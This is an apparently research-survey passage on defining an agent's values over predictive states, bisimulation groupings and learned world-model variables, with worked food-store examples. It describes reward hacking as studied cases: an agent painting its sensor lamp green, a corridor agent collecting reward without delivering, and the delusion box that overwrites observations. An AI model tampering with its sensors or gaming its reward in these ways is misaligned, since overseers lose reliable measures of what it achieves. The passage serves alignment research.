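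The theorem covers beliefs but not hidden states. A belief state is predictive because the agent computes it from the history, but the agent can't compute the true condition of the food that way. When Rosas and colleagues apply bisimulation to models of hidden states, different starting models can reduce to different final models, and they know of no general algorithm for finding the smallest one. Values on predictions thus have a uniqueness guarantee that values on hidden states lack. The guarantee requires exact prediction and a fixed set of actions and observations, and both conditions cause problems later.

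### Rewards as the results of experiments

In the example so far, a designer has translated a known preference about food into a formula about lamps. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, asks more generally which reward functions make sense on predictions. Kosoy's motivation is that agents can care about things they do not perceive. For example, a donor in Dominica who pays to protect someone in Africa from malaria may never see the result.

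Kosoy gives an example in which the obvious approach, putting the reward on hidden states, fails completely. An agent starts in a state worth ½. At each step it picks one of two actions, one leading to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0. The two hypotheses disagree about which action leads to which state. The observation is always the same, so no experiment can distinguish the hypotheses. With even odds and a discount factor of 0.9, every policy has an expected discounted total of 5, while an agent that knew the true hypothesis would collect 9.5. The agent can never close this gap through experience, because the reward differs between two states with identical observable consequences.

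Kosoy therefore replaces hidden states with instrumental states, built up one step at a time:

- A zero-step instrumental state is a single point, because it predicts nothing.
- An instrumental state for n + 1 steps gives, for each action, the probability of each observation, and for each observation that can occur, the n-step instrumental state that would follow.

In the food store, a one-step instrumental state is the number p. A two-step state also includes the chance of green after a green lamp and the chance of green after a red lamp. Extending this to infinitely many steps gives the full instrumental state, which contains the same information as a whole row of the system-dynamics matrix.

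Kosoy proves that any two different instrumental states differ in what the agent would observe under some policy, so experiments can detect every distinction in the space. Kosoy also proves that mixing two instrumental states in proportions w and 1 − w gives the same predictions as a lottery that puts the agent in the first state with probability w and in the second otherwise.

This second fact restricts the reward. A standard argument in decision theory, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, says that a lottery is worth the weighted average of its prizes. No experiment can distinguish the mixture from the lottery, so the mixture must be worth the same average. Formally, the reward R has to be affine:

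R(wx + (1 − w)y) = wR(x) + (1 − w)R(y)

Kosoy also requires R to be continuous, so that a small change in the predictions makes only a small change in the reward, with predictions counting for less the further ahead they are. A reward of 1 if the lamp never again shows red would break this rule. A lamp with a one-in-a-billion chance of showing red at each step is almost indistinguishable from one that is always green, but it will certainly show red eventually, so it would get a reward of 0 while the always-green lamp would get 1.

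The main theorem connects such rewards to experiments, where an experiment is a policy that eventually stops in every possible environment, followed by a payoff that depends on what the agent did and saw. If the payoffs are bounded, their expected value is a continuous affine function of the instrumental state when the experiment starts. Conversely, every continuous affine reward between 0 and 1 is the expected payoff of some experiment with payoffs between −2 and 2. The proof splits the reward into a part that depends on the first few steps and a series of ever smaller corrections that depend on longer stretches. It constructs an experiment for each part, and the agent runs one of them at random.

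For the formula 2p − 0.6, the experiment is a single look at the lamp, where green has a value of 1.4 and red has a value of −0.6. The average is 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1 for sound food and 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0 for spoiled food. One look therefore gives a crude estimate of the formula's value that is correct on average.

The reward can depend on what the agent would see if it ran an experiment, even if it never runs it, and running it may even destroy the value. Kosoy imagines an agent that wants paperclips inside a closed box. The agent uses levers to shape scrap metal in the box and can look in through a shuttered window, but opening the shutter also makes the machinery thrash about and ruin the metal's shape. The agent can open the shutter now and then to learn which lever movements work, but it has to leave the shutter closed most of the time to keep its paperclips.

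Because such rewards can be measured, an agent can learn to pursue them. Kosoy proves this for a simplified case in which the agent sees a label for each state but does not know the reward that goes with it. For example, a robot might have to sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. The learning algorithm alternates between ordinary action and running the experiment that measures the reward. If no mistake is irreversible and the experiments are short enough on average, the loss from the agent's initial ignorance shrinks towards zero as it puts more weight on the future.

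### Defined in every ontology

Kosoy describes these reward functions as "automatically defined in all ontologies". In any POMDP with the same actions and observations, each hidden state implies definite predictions, and so corresponds to exactly one instrumental state. A reward on instrumental states therefore assigns a reward to every hidden state of every such model, including models nobody has thought of yet.

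This is an advantage over the belief state, which could not represent frozen food. Once the agent has learned that frozen food keeps giving a green lamp with probability 0.55, the formula 2p − 0.6 gives the store a value of 0.5.

Still, nobody decided that frozen food was worth half as much as sound food. Here the choice of core tests begins to matter. All three of the following rules give 1 to sound food and 0 to spoiled food, and they agree on every mixture of the two:

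| Rule based on the chance that | Worth of frozen food |
|---|---|
| the lamp is green now | 0.50 |
| the lamp is green now and at the next step | 0.42 |
| the lamp is green ten steps from now | 1.43 |

The last rule ranks frozen food above sound food, because sound food has usually spoiled after ten steps and frozen food has not. A designer who knew only about sound and spoiled food would have no reason to prefer one rule to another.

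Kosoy acknowledges the problem but doesn't solve it. A reward given in one ontology fixes the function at a few points of a much larger space, and many affine functions have the same values at those points. One proposal is to choose the function with the smallest slope. In the food store, this means using the experiment that best separates spoiled food from unspoiled food. But the natural ways of measuring slope usually leave several functions tied for the smallest. Another proposal is to choose the function computed by the shortest program, or to average over functions and give simple ones more weight. Kosoy also sees no reason why De Blanc's method of translating rewards between models should produce an affine function.

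A refinement, such as splitting sound food into fresh and stale, can cause the same trouble. If both kinds give a green lamp with probability 0.8, the formula 2p − 0.6 still assigns 1 to each, as fixed values should. But if fresh food gives a green lamp with probability 0.85 and stale food with probability 0.7, the formula assigns 1.1 and 0.8. Stale food has lost value that it had under the old model, even though the reward function on predictions is unchanged. So a reward function "defined in all ontologies" assigns a definite number to every new situation, but that number may not match food's old value.

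### Values that predictions cannot hold

The affine condition also excludes some preferences that are easy to state. Suppose a sealed box has two buttons. Pressing either one shows a light or nothing and then resets the box, so nobody can try both buttons on the same box. There are four kinds of box: neither button would light, only the left would, only the right would, or both would. An even chance of "both" or "neither" gives each button a 0.5 chance of lighting, and so does an even chance of "only left" or "only right", so no experiment can distinguish these two cases.

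A designer who wants boxes in which both buttons would light should value the first case at 0.5 and the second at 0. An affine reward cannot do this, because it must make "both" worth as much as "only left" plus "only right" minus "neither". If the other three kinds of box are worth 0, "both" is worth 0 too.

*Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) derives the general rule for systems with finitely many hidden states. For each core test, the paper lists the probability of success from every hidden state. A linear function of the predictive state can reproduce a reward on hidden states exactly when the reward is a weighted sum of those lists. In the food store, the lists are (0.8, 0.3) for green and (0.2, 0.7) for red, and the reward (1, 0) equals 1.4 times the first minus 0.6 times the second. Those weights are the payoffs in the lamp experiment.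 If there are as many core tests as hidden states, a linear function can reproduce every reward. The compact predictive states that researchers most admire have far fewer core tests than hidden states, so they are the most likely to be unable to reproduce a given reward.

In Baisero and Amato's main example, an agent walks along a corridor of five cells, picks up a load at one end and delivers it at the other. It sees whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or in between, but not whether it is carrying anything. Five positions and two load conditions make ten hidden states, but there are only five core tests, because the load never affects what the agent will see. The predictive state therefore discards the load, and the best linear approximation of the reward has to be the same whether the agent is loaded or empty. The agent can then collect reward by staying near one end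 and delivering nothing. They also found that quite a few standard POMDPs in a public collection fail the same condition, and that any error in the reward has a high chance of ruining the resulting policy.

This example is awkward because the agent could easily know whether it is loaded by remembering which end it visited last. Kosoy's framework allows for such cases with semi-instrumental rewards, which depend on the history as well as the instrumental state. But an agent that forgets the history may never be able to estimate such a reward again. The class is also so broad that every policy is optimal for some semi-instrumental reward, so we learn little about what an agent is trying to achieve from knowing that it has one.

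Baisero and Amato fix this problem by predicting rewards as well as observations, which separates "loaded" from "empty" and restores the correct policies. But the state then depends on the reward, and someone has to define the reward on hidden states first.

Some distinctions affect neither past nor future readings. In the earlier example of a point on a circle, the point and its mirror image turning the other way have the same predictive state, so a preference for the upper half still needs some fact from outside the readings. Human concern for things never seen suggests that some agents value things no reading would ever reveal, though whether they can reasonably do so is a separate question.

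### Models with negative probabilities

The two-button box has four kinds of hidden state, but its predictions depend on two numbers, the chances that the left and right buttons light. A model with three states can therefore reproduce these predictions if its weights can be negative. It represents a "both" box as "only left" with weight 1, "only right" with weight 1 and "neither" with weight −1. The weights add up to 1, as probabilities should, and correctly predict that each button will light.

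Rosas and colleagues call models of this kind generalised transducers. A simple linear procedure can always reduce them to the smallest possible number of dimensions, which is not true of ordinary models. But nobody can simulate the hidden course of events in such a model, because an event cannot have a negative probability such as −1. The model's states are useful for calculation but do not represent conditions the world could be in.

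Singh and colleagues cite a system of rank 3 that no POMDP with finitely many hidden states can model, and explain that predictive states can model it because their update weights may be negative. A designer could not assign values to that system's hidden states one by one, because there would be infinitely many, but an affine reward on predictions still works. In the two-button box, the weights 1, 1 and −1 give "both" the value that the affine condition requires.

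Ordinary training seems to produce such states. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained transformers and recurrent networks to predict the next symbol of several random processes. One process has three hidden states, another needs infinitely many although a single quantum bit could generate it, and a third cannot be generated by any finite quantum system. They then looked for an affine map from each network's activations to the states of the smallest model that generates the process. They found a close match in trained networks of different architectures, but not in networks with random weights.

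This favors defining values on predictions, because an affine reward composed with an affine map is still affine, so a simple readout of the activations could compute it. The result also makes it less likely that such a network contains an explicit list of states of the world. The map must be refitted for each network, unless the values use only predictions that the network already outputs.

### New sensors, new actions and death

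Kosoy's construction fixes the sets of actions and observations at the start. If the agent gains a sensor, it gains tests, and the space of instrumental states grows. As long as the old sensor still works, the old reward extends to the larger space without using the new sensor. Two stores that differ only in smell then have the same value, as fixed values require if the old standard did not depend on smell.

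A problem can arise when the new sensor replaces the old one. Suppose an odour sensor reads "clean" with probability 0.9 for sound food and 0.2 for spoiled food. While both sensors are running, the agent can learn that (c − 0.2) ÷ 0.7, where c is the chance of a clean reading, matches 2p − 0.6. It can then calculate the value without the lamp. But frozen food has little smell. If it also reads "clean" with probability 0.9, its value jumps from 0.5 to 1 when the lamp is removed, and the agent could not have predicted this from what it learned about sound and spoiled food.

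A change in the old sensor is just as serious, because values on predictions depend on sensors rather than labels. The constants in 2p − 0.6 come from the designer's beliefs about the lamp. If spoiled food actually gives a green lamp half the time, the formula values it at 0.4. With a reward on hidden states, spoiled food would have stayed at 0 and only the belief would have needed correcting.

New actions make this worse, because the agent might be able to change the sensor itself. If it learns to paint the lamp green, p rises to 1 and the formula gives 1.4, more than it could give for any food. The designer can choose a better experiment, such as opening the door and looking, which has probability b of showing sound food. Painting the lamp then achieves nothing, though the same problem returns if the agent learns to tamper with what it sees through the door. Kosoy's theorem guarantees that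 some experiment corresponds to each reward, but the designer still has to choose one that measures what they care about.

Death is a special case because a dead agent runs no experiments. Kosoy considers a bodyguard robot that can save a person only by blocking bullets with its own body. The simplest way to model death is as a special observation that the agent receives forever afterwards. All deaths then have the same instrumental state and so the same reward, which gives the robot no reason to prefer a death that saves the person to one that doesn't. One could instead model the dead agent as a ghost that still watches the world but cannot affect it, though Kosoy finds this too fragile. Allowing rewards on unobservable states would solve the problem but lose the learning guarantee. Kosoy's preferred direction is an agent that defers to an outside adviser for the values of states in which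 it no longer exists.

### Learning predictive states from data

In 2001, Littman, Sutton and Singh could only speculate about how to learn predictive states. Spectral learning, a later method, estimates part of the system-dynamics matrix from data and finds a low-rank approximation to it. This method avoids guessing at hidden states but needs data from an agent that explores widely, for example by acting at random. In *Approximate Predictive State Representations*, Wolfe, James and Singh (2008) warned that learning exact models cannot scale to complex systems, and began developing a theory of approximate models.

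*PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2022) presents the first algorithm that explores on its own and provably finds a near-optimal policy with a reasonable amount of data. The number of samples it needs grows polynomially with the rank, the episode length, the number of actions and a few other quantities, and inversely with the square of the permitted error. It does not depend polynomially on the number of possible observations, so the method can in principle handle rich sensors. The guarantee assumes that the algorithm is given a set of tests that includes enough core tests, and that the true system is among the models it considers.

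One of the other quantities is 1/α, where α is small if histories that matter differ only slightly in their predictions. When α is small, a small error in a prediction can cause a large error in worth. In the food store example, an error of 0.01 in p changes the worth by 0.02 with the original lamp. If the lamp were green with probability 0.56 for sound food and 0.55 for spoiled food, the worth would be (p − 0.55) ÷ 0.01. The same error would then change the worth by 1, the full difference between sound and spoiled food, so predictions that are nearly perfect by ordinary standards can still be useless for evaluation.

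Zhan and colleagues' guarantee is also about policy performance, with rewards that the agent observes at every step. This is weaker than a guarantee of accurate predictions for every test. If an agent values what it would see behind the door but almost never opens it, the agent may predict poorly what opening the door would reveal, which is the test its values depend on.

When the predictions are good, though, finite data causes only small errors in value, because the reward is a continuous function of the predictions. For example, two training runs that estimate p as 0.627 and 0.630 give the store values that differ by 0.006. If the values were attached to hidden labels instead, swapping the labels could reverse the verdict without any error in prediction.

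Causal states are stricter, because two histories share one only if their predictions match exactly, and no finite record can establish that. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, therefore use approximate causal states. They train a recurrent network to predict the next observation, extract states from it, and find that these states help agents learn grid mazes, a first-person shooter and Atari games with a flickering screen. The designer must then choose a tolerance, which determines whether 0.627 and 0.630 belong to the same state. Attaching values directly to p avoids that choice, but a designer who wants a manageable list of states needs a measure of how differently two states behave, which bisimulation metrics provide.

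## Values on states grouped by how they behave

Bisimulation, which earlier merged two copies of "sound" into one state, comes from the study of concurrent computer programs. There, two states of a process are equivalent if every transition out of either one has a matching transition out of the other that leads to an equivalent state. In 2003 Givan, Dean and Greig adapted the idea to decision problems with rewards. Their version uses the immediate reward as the outcome. For every action, states in the same group must have the same reward and the same chance of moving to each group.

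Many groupings satisfy these conditions, including the trivial one in which every state has its own group. The useful one is the coarsest, which merges every pair of states that the conditions allow.

Groups of states that behave alike are promising carriers for fixed values. States in the same group have the same reward, so any reward function on the states is also a function of the groups. The groups don't depend on how the states are named, so a training run that swaps two labels or duplicates a state produces the same groups.

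### From groups to distances

As with causal states, exact matching is fragile when the probabilities come from data. Suppose the food store can hold two kinds of sound food, one that spoils with chance 0.10 per step and another that spoils with chance 0.11. Bisimulation keeps them apart, and would still do so if the second chance were 0.1001. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, therefore replaced the yes-or-no question with a distance. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, writes it in a form that is easy to compare with value functions:

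d(s, t) = maxₐ [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ × W(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ]

Here R is the reward, γ is the discount factor and P(s, a) is the probability distribution over next states. W is the transport distance between two distributions, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other, where d(u, v) is the distance from state u to state v.

The distance appears on both sides, so the equation defines it as a fixed point. One can start with all distances at 0, compute the right-hand side, feed the results back in and repeat. Ferns and colleagues prove that this procedure converges, and that the final distance between two states is 0 exactly when they are bisimilar.

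Let us treat the two conditions of the food store as visible for now. After one step, sound food is still sound with probability 0.9, while spoiled food is certainly spoiled. Turning the first distribution into the second means moving 0.9 of the probability from sound to spoiled, so

d = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × d, which gives d = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.81) = 5.26

The successive estimates are 0, 1, 1.81, 2.47 and so on. The limit is exactly the gap between the value functions of sound food (5.26) and spoiled food (0). In general, the distance is an upper bound on that gap:

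|V\*(s) − V\*(t)| ≤ d(s, t)

where V\* is the value function under the best policy. The proof compares the two recursions. V\* differs between two states by at most the reward gap plus the discounted gap in average V\* one step later. If V\* never differs between two states by more than d, the gap between those averages can't exceed the transport cost.

The bound can be very loose. Castro gives an example in which one action gives a reward of K in state s and a different action gives a reward of K in state t. With a discount of 0.9, both states have an optimal value of 10K, but the distance between them is 10K because the metric compares the same action in both states. A later variant, lax bisimulation, can match an action in one state with a different action in the other, so it gives these two states a distance of 0.

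The two kinds of sound food are 0.24 apart, which again equals the gap in their value functions. A designer who wanted fewer states could merge them by accepting a small tolerance, but the guarantee is weak. Ferns and colleagues show that if every state in a group lies within ε of a chosen centre, the optimal values in the merged model are off by at most 2ε ÷ (1 − γ), in the units used here. With ε = 0.25 and a discount of 0.9, this bound is 5, almost the whole difference between sound and spoiled food.

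A tolerance also weakens the link to fixed values. All states in an exact group have the same reward, but states grouped with a tolerance may have slightly different rewards. Closeness also depends on both the values and the dynamics. In the earlier example of failed cooling, the distance between sound and spoiled food falls from 5.26 to 3.57, along with the value function. So groups built with a tolerance can change even when the values and the list of states stay the same.

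### The reward has to come first

If the reward is instead 0 in both conditions of the store, the equation becomes d = 0.81 × d, whose only solution is 0, so bisimulation merges sound and spoiled food. The lamp still distinguishes them, but the definition of bisimulation does not include the lamp.

Ferns and colleagues give a similar example with four states and one action. If no state has a reward, all four are bisimilar. If one state gets a positive reward, however small, it forms its own group, and two of the others stay together only if they have exactly the same chance of reaching it.

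Using bisimulation to decide what values should be defined on is circular. It groups states relative to a reward function, so somebody must already have defined the values on a finer set of states. Bisimulation then finds the smallest set of states that can hold those values and predict their consequences. This is useful, but it doesn't help a designer who hasn't yet decided what to value.

Grouping states by how they behave also makes values hard to correct. Suppose fresh and stale food both have a reward of 1 and spoil at the same rate, so they share a group. If the designer later decides that stale food is worth only 0.6, the agent has no separate internal state for stale food to which it can assign that value.

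A reward defined on predictions gave frozen food a value that nobody had chosen. Bisimulation cannot assign frozen food to a group until someone supplies its reward, which is arguably safer because the missing reward is visible. But learning the groups with a neural network removes this advantage, because the network will map frozen food to some internal state whether or not anyone has decided what it is worth.

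The distances also do not show which states are good. They depend only on the size of reward differences, so rewarding spoiled food instead of sound food would produce the same metric. Some networks learn to place states as points whose distances match the metric. In the food store, such a network has to put two points 5.26 apart, but either one can be sound food. Retraining could therefore reverse a utility function written on the coordinates. The safe course is to relearn the map from internal states to rewards after each retraining, which requires fresh examples of rewarded situations.

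### Matching observations instead

The original bisimulation did not use rewards, and we can also do without them by comparing what the agent would observe. In the food store, the probability of green differs by 0.5 between sound and spoiled food. If we use this difference in place of the reward difference, the distance satisfies d = 0.5 + 0.81 × d, so d = 2.63. The two states remain distinct even if nobody has assigned any values.

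This version also limits how much values can differ. If a reward changes by at most L for each unit of difference in the observation probabilities, the values of two states differ by at most L × d. The earlier formula for the worth of the current step, 2p − 0.6, has L = 2, so the limit is 2 × 2.63 = 5.26, which equals the actual gap. The same metric therefore works for every reward of this kind, including rewards a designer adds later. Rosas and colleagues used this type of bisimulation to reach the unique minimal predictive model.

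The disadvantage of matching observations is that the groups preserve every distinction the sensors reveal. If a camera in the store also shows a street through the window, the agent must keep track of the traffic. Matching rewards would discard the traffic, which is why most machine learning researchers prefer it. Matching observations also merges situations that no sensor can tell apart, a weakness shared by all values defined on predictions.

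Other reward-free metrics discard more information, and can discard distinctions that matter to people. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) mentions one that compares states only by what the agent can control. The food store has a single action, so the agent controls nothing there, and such a metric need not separate sound food from spoiled food. People often care about things they cannot influence, so controllability seems a poor basis for values.

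### Distances that move with the policy

Taking the maximum over actions makes the original metric slow to compute and, in Castro's view, too pessimistic. It can separate two states because of an action no sensible agent would take. Castro therefore defined a version for a given policy π, which compares the average reward and the next-state distribution under π. The value bound still holds, but for the value function of π instead of the optimal one.

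Adding a second action, heating, to the food store shows what this changes. If the agent waits, fresh and stale food both spoil with chance 0.1 per step. If it heats, fresh food still spoils with chance 0.1, but stale food spoils at once. Both kinds are worth 1 per step while they last. If the agent always waits, the distance between fresh and stale food is 0. If it always heats, the distance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.26, because 0.9 of the probability has to move from fresh to spoiled. The original metric gives 4.26 whatever the agent does.

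An agent that has always waited may therefore have merged fresh and stale food, and then it cannot represent the better policy of heating only fresh food. The values stay correct in this example because both are worth 1, but they may not if rewards depend on actions. The policy-dependent metric compares only average rewards, so two states can share a group even though an action the agent never takes has a reward of 1 in one state and −1 in the other. Such a grouping fails part (c) of the test for fixed values, which covers changes of policy.

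The policy-dependent metric can also separate states by irrelevant details if the policy responds to them. Suppose the agent heats the food whenever a lorry passes the window. Stale food then has different prospects depending on whether a lorry is outside, so the metric separates the two cases. Luo and colleagues prove that the original metric removes noise perfectly when the noise evolves independently and does not affect the reward. Under the same conditions, the policy-dependent metric does so if the policy ignores the noise, but this is not guaranteed for all policies, even optimal ones.

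These problems are hard to avoid because learning algorithms nearly always use a policy-dependent version. The best-known of these algorithms is Deep Bisimulation for Control, which Zhang, McAllister and colleagues published in 2021. It trains an encoder, a network that turns observations into internal states, so that the distance between two internal states matches the difference in their rewards plus the discounted distance between their predicted next states. The agent learns its policy on those internal states while the encoder is being trained.

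Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) point out in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* that the target of this training changes with every policy update. The algorithm's convergence proof assumed that the policy keeps improving, but they object that the policy depends on the encoder, so a bad encoder can stop that improvement.

### When rewards are rare

Grouping states by behavior works worst when the agent seldom encounters a reward. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove that, under the policy-dependent metric, the distance between two states is at most the largest reward difference under the current policy divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. If transitions are deterministic, the average distance equals the average reward difference divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, an average reward difference of 0.001 gives an average distance of 0.01. If the agent's policy never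 reaches a reward, all distances are 0 and a perfectly trained encoder maps every state to one point, which leaves the agent with nothing to base a better policy on.

A designer who cares mainly about preventing a rare accident has this kind of reward. An agent that has never come near the accident may have no internal state that represents the danger, in which case its values cannot refer to that danger.

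In their experiments, the learned metric also failed in the opposite way. They made a pole-balancing task harder by shrinking the rewarded range of angles to 1% of its usual size. Under Deep Bisimulation for Control, the internal states grew without limit and the agent failed, while a standard algorithm with no metric solved the task. When they added irrelevant noise to the observations, the standard algorithm failed too. The version that succeeded limited the size of the internal states and gave the agent an extra reward for visiting situations it predicted badly.

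That extra reward makes the agent group states partly by how surprising they are. Surprise is unrelated to the designer's values, and it changes as the agent learns. A second remedy trains the internal states so that the action taken between two consecutive states can be inferred from them. This keeps information about what the agent can control, so it doesn't help with a danger the agent can't control.

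*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) replaces differences between observed rewards with differences between predicted rewards. It proves that the distances between states then do not all become zero, assuming the reward predictor has some random error. But if the true rewards are all equal, only that error separates the states. This may be enough to keep an agent exploring, but it gives no reason to expect separate states for the things a designer cares about.

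### What the large tests found

Until recently, researchers judged learned metrics mostly by how much reward their agents collected. Luo and colleagues also measured directly how well the encoders filter out noise. They compared five methods with two baselines on 20 tasks with numerical readings and 14 with images, adding different kinds of noise to make 370 task configurations. Their measure, the denoising factor, compares the distance between internal states for two observations of the same underlying state with the distance for two random observations. A perfect encoder scores 1, and one that filters no noise scores about 0.

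The denoising factor is close to what a test of fixed values needs, since it measures whether the same situation leads to the same internal state.

The results were disappointing for metric learning. Deep Bisimulation for Control did worst overall. DeepMDP, one of the baselines, has no metric and trains its internal state to predict the reward and the next internal state. With layer normalisation, a standard rescaling of a network's activations, it performed about as well as the best metric method. On a task of turning an object with a robotic finger, layer normalisation raised DeepMDP's score from 168 to 926 out of 1,000. SimSR, the strongest metric method on numerical tasks, rose from 885 to 917, while Deep Bisimulation for Control stayed below 100.

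To isolate the effect of the metric, Luo and colleagues then trained separate encoders on data from the same agent. Encoders trained only to match the metric filtered out some noise, but less than encoders trained only to predict their own next state. Adding the metric to self-prediction generally did not help, and adding reward prediction helped only a little.

Because self-prediction does not use rewards, this suggests that much of the benefit credited to behavioural distances does not depend on the circular part of their definition. But self-prediction does not fully solve the problem. An encoder that maps everything to a single point predicts its own next state perfectly, so self-prediction alone does not guarantee that the internal states will distinguish what a designer values. The data also still depended on a reward, because the agent that collected it was pursuing one.

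### Grouping histories and beliefs

So far we have treated the condition of the food as visible. Under partial observability, we could group hidden states, belief states or whole histories, and the choice matters. *The Wasserstein Believer* (Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues, 2023) calls bisimulation "challenging in POMDPs" and cites a 2009 study of it by Castro, Panangaden and Precup.

Bisimulation on hidden states can merge states that have different observation probabilities. Suppose some of the food stores have a broken lamp that shows green half the time, whatever the food is like. Sound food behind a working lamp and sound food behind a broken one have the same reward and spoil at the same rate, so bisimulation merges them. But the merged state has no single probability of showing green, so the agent can't use it to update its beliefs. The grouping has to match observation probabilities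 as well, or the agent has to group beliefs or histories instead.

Grouping beliefs works well here. If the reward for a belief b is b itself, the distance between two beliefs is 5.26 × |b − b′|. The metric separates the two histories that looked the same under a window of three readings, since their beliefs of 0.89 and 0.20 are 3.6 apart. If the reward is zero, all beliefs merge, so moving from states to beliefs does not remove the circularity.

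An agent that cannot compute exact beliefs needs a summary of its history that is good enough. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues call such a summary an approximate information state. It has to predict the expected reward to within some error ε, and the distribution of its own next value to within a distance δ. This is the approximate form of the two conditions for bisimulation, applied to histories. If the value function computed from the summary changes by at most L per unit of distance, each step adds an error of at most ε + γLδ, and the total error in value is at most

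(ε + γLδ) ÷ (1 − γ)

For example, a window of three lamp readings has to assign one expected reward to both of the histories above. It will be wrong by about 0.35 for at least one of them, so ε is at least that large and the bound is at least 3.5. A longer window reduces ε. The bound is useful because a designer can estimate both errors from data, without a list of hidden states. But ε is an error in expected reward, so the designer again has to supply the reward first.

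Avalos and colleagues learn a model with its own hidden states, together with a network that updates beliefs over them. They prove that the average gap between values in the real environment and in the model is at most the sum of six training errors, divided by 1 − γ. They also prove that histories with similar learned beliefs have similar optimal values, up to an error term. For each of the two histories compared, this term is divided by the history's probability. If a history occurs one time in a million, the training errors are multiplied by a million, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about rare histories.

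The method also needs access to the true state during training, for example from a simulator or extra sensors. This is a strong requirement, but it suits fixed values rather well because the designer can define the reward on true states and check that the model's states carry it. Of the three agents tested, only the method's agent learned a task that required remembering a card from eight steps earlier. On a pole-balancing task with hidden velocities, an ordinary recurrent network learned faster, but both ended with similar scores.

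### Exact groups in learned world models

Because the distances seem to contribute little, a natural next step is to learn the groups directly. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder that turns a history into an internal state, along with models that predict the reward and the next internal state. An adversary network also predicts the next internal state, but it receives the full history. Whenever the adversary predicts better, the internal state must have lost relevant information, and training pushes the encoder to restore it.

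They prove that if perfect prediction is possible and the data cover all histories and actions, the best encoder groups histories by bisimulation. Their actual encoder adds noise to the internal state, so it can only approximate this grouping. The theorem doesn't imply that the encoder will discard irrelevant details, because keeping the whole history also satisfies the definition. The pressure to discard them comes from the internal state's limited capacity, which the theory doesn't cover.

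The experiments went much better than those with learned distances. On six control tasks with moving video backgrounds, changing colours and a shifting camera, the mean scores were:

| Method | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Exact groups, with the adversary | 701 |
| The same without the adversary | 606 |
| Best earlier method | 599 |
| The same network trained to reconstruct images | 417 |
| Deep Bisimulation for Control | 68 |

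In a separate task, a robot arm lifted a cube in front of photographs of real rooms. The researchers measured how often the nearest neighbours of each internal state came from the same room. The rate was 8%, compared with 41% for DreamerV3, a world model that learns by reconstructing images, and about 1% expected by chance. The grouping therefore ignored the room fairly well, though not completely.

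The encoder also merged situations that a person would consider different. In a task where a two-part arm reaches for a target, it placed configurations close together if one was a rotation of the other, because the best actions are the same. This compresses the state well, but if the designer later decides that the arm must not point towards a person standing to its left, the internal state may no longer show which way is left. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, the representation has to be relearned when the reward changes.

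Huang, Freed and Choset (2026) show in *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* that the groups depend on what the agent can do as well as on its rewards. They consider agents that plan with skills, such as "walk to the next corner", instead of single movements. Two histories may share a group if they allow the same skills and if each skill has the same expected total reward and the same discounted chances of ending in each group. They prove that any grouping that is valid for a set of skills is also valid for longer skills made by chaining them, so longer skills can allow coarser groups.

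They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze by measuring how well a separate network could recover parts of the robot's state from the internal state. With skills of 20 steps, an internal state carrying 56 bits recovered the robot's position with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. With skills of 5 steps, an internal state carrying 121 bits reached only 0.90. The longer skills led the encoder to drop the joint angles and speeds, which the planner no longer needed.

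Under the theorem, an agent that learns to chain its old skills can keep its old groups and any values defined on them, but it may have to split those groups if it learns a skill that isn't a chain of old ones. The definition compares only the total reward over each skill, so it can merge a history in which something bad happens halfway through with one in which the same loss is spread evenly. A designer who wants to forbid certain events at every moment has to build that prohibition into the reward before the agent forms its groups.

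Huang and colleagues also make the groups less dependent on a single reward. Their reward model takes a goal as an input, but their encoder does not. At the optimum, the encoder's groups are therefore valid for every goal in the training set, so a designer can switch between those goals without retraining the encoder. The groups may not be valid for goals outside the set. Training on a wider range of goals requires finer groups, and an encoder that had to serve every reward defined on observations would need to keep everything that helps predict those observations. Many world models aim for something close to this by learning to predict or reconstruct the sensor data.

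## Values on the internal states of trained world models

A learned world model contains variables for things the agent cannot see, so a designer could attach values to those variables. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes that the agent first infer a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then compute utility from the model's internal variables.

Hibbard wanted to stop agents from tampering with their own observations. Ring and Orseau had imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace what its sensors show. They argued that an agent with utility defined on observations would use the box, because it can always supply the observations with the highest utility.

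### An agent that wants to match a hidden variable

In Hibbard's main example, the world has three variables, s, r and v, each either 0 or 1. At every step:

- r takes the previous value of s;
- v takes the previous value of r;
- s becomes 1 if exactly one of the previous r and v was 1, and 0 otherwise, except that with probability 0.01 it comes out the other way.

The agent observes s and v but never r. It also has a delusion box that can overwrite its readings of both s and v. At each step it guesses the value of r, and its utility is 1 if the guess is correct and 0 if not.

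The agent starts with no model, so this description does not yet refer to anything. The agent therefore spends a training period only learning. It finds that the readings usually run through a cycle of seven steps. Two variables with two values each have only four combinations, so the model needs a third to keep track of the cycle. The cycle also usually resumes at the right place after the agent switches the box on and off again, so all three variables must belong to the world and not to the readings. The shortest model that fits has a hidden variable that behaves like r, and the description now refers to that variable.

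Hibbard proves that the agent leaves the box off after training. Because r equals the previous s, an agent that saw s one step ago can match r every time. If the box had hidden that reading, the agent would have to work out r from older readings, and its chance of a match would fall to 0.99, or to about 0.66 after 100 hidden readings in a row. Fake readings can't make up for this loss, because the utility depends on r and not on the readings.

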